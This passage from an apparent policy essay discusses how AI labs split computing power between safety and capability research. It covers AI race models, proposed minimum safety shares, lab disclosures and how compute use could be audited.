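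So in this model spillover makes safety research easier for the lab to do, whereas most safety researchers treat spillover only as a drawback. The difference arises because Gan studies a single lab that must finish its takeoff and whose customers benefit when it does. The calculation leaves out rivals that copy the new methods and the extra investment that a better product attracts, both of which would make spillover more harmful.

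### What competing labs would choose

Gan's regulator can impose a division of computing power, but competing labs would choose their own. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each has a reason to skimp on safety to finish first. In the model, more teams and greater hostility between them can both make disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also rises when teams know more about one another.

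Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed, and catastrophe becomes more likely. With enough firms, they keep racing even when they expect the outcome to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that this happens because a firm that drops out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

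In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also makes AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra on safety, but more dangerous when there are many. A funder who gives chips to labs should therefore attach conditions. According to Gan, Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool". If a donor gave a lab's safety team 5 points' worth of chips, the lab could move 5 points of its own computing power from safety to capability research, leaving safety no better off.

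A firm that credibly commits to more safety may also lead its rivals to slow down, which can leave all of them better off. This makes an enforceable safety minimum more attractive to the firms, since each gives up less of its competitive position when its rivals must follow the same rule. These models are highly simplified, and none measures how strongly real companies would respond.

### Proposed minimum shares

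The AI Futures Project proposes that American labs use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The safety minimum would start at about 5%, so that a lab secretly using all of it for capability research would do little harm. It would rise once the rules seemed to work. The group also recommends a trial with a minimum between 5% and 20%.

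The AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% for safety would advance capability as much as another 5% for capability research. In Gan's model, a lab that moved from the 50/5/45 split to these shares would take about 28 months to complete its takeoff instead of 18. Safety learning would be about 62% faster each month, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to roughly 20%. This is a much bigger fall than in Gan's main case, but the move would also take away nine-tenths of capability research's computing power and delay the most advanced models by ten months. The delay would use up most of the year that the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if American development stopped.

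The two approaches differ on when to slow down. The AI Futures Project objects that fixed shares add most of the extra time at fairly low levels of capability. It would rather slow down late in the takeoff, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can do more of the safety work. Gan finds that cuts to capability research should mostly come early, because an early delay postpones every later level and gives safety knowledge longer to accumulate. The AI Futures Project's view is stronger if AI greatly improves safety research during the takeoff, which Gan's main case assumes won't happen.

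Both minimums have loopholes. A lab could have an outside customer generate training data and then buy it, so the AI Futures Project would ban labs from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. A lab could also describe capability research as safety research. The proposal mainly addresses this by requiring the lab to publish the results and most of the code. A lab that used its safety allocation for capability research would then fund all of the work and share the benefits with its competitors.

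Publication could also make the safety research less useful, because researchers may avoid testing a lab's real training methods, the ones that most need testing, if they have to reveal them. The AI Futures Project would therefore let auditors approve exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design, while making sure that any advance in capability still becomes public. This seems a reasonable compromise, but auditors would have to make some of the judgements that publication was meant to avoid.

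### What labs disclose

Few figures on safety's share of computing power are public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety accounted for about 6% of its research and development computing power from 13 to 20 July 2026. AI-driven research and development accounted for about 12%. The 6% is lower than safety's share in the 50/5/45 split, where safety gets 5 of the 55 points that go to research, or 9%.

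The estimate covers a single week, and Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels. Anthropic otherwise plans its computing power as a whole rather than by individual workload. It intends to let outside evaluators monitor such measurements from inside the company, which would make later figures more credible.

Estimates for other years and companies use even broader categories. Gan cites figures that put research and development at about three-quarters of OpenAI's spending on computing power in 2024 and about half in 2025, and at about 60% of Anthropic's in 2025. None of these figures separates safety from capability. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, doesn't set an amount of computing power for safety.

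### How anyone could check the figures

A useful disclosure would have to account for every chip. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log its workloads, including who ran them, on which chips and for how long. People and AI systems would sort the workloads into categories, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects it had counted as non-capability work, with projects that used more computing power more likely to be chosen. An outside auditor would check the results.

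Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. That would be accurate enough to tell whether a lab was roughly meeting a 70% minimum for customers. But if the error were 6 percentage points of the lab's total computing power, it could hide an entire 5% safety allocation.

Sorting the workloads is difficult because much research improves both safety and capability. Dean and Larsen would count any work that advances capability as capability research, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, likewise would rather mistakenly count harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. They would largely ignore activities that use little computing power. They would consider removing the exemption for narrow safety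 work if such work proved too hard to identify.

This caution makes sense for a limit on capability research, but the same definition could discourage useful safety work. Scalable oversight and some training on human feedback would probably count towards the limit, so a lab might drop them in favour of work that makes its models more profitable. Requiring a minimum amount of published safety research avoids part of this problem, because regulators mainly have to check that the lab published its results.

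Frequent disclosure might also intensify competition, if *Racing to the precipice* is right that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. A lab that saw a rival increase its capability research might do the same. Regulators could reduce this danger by giving the detailed figures only to auditors and publishing whether each lab met its minimums. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, who could see such figures without passing them to competitors.
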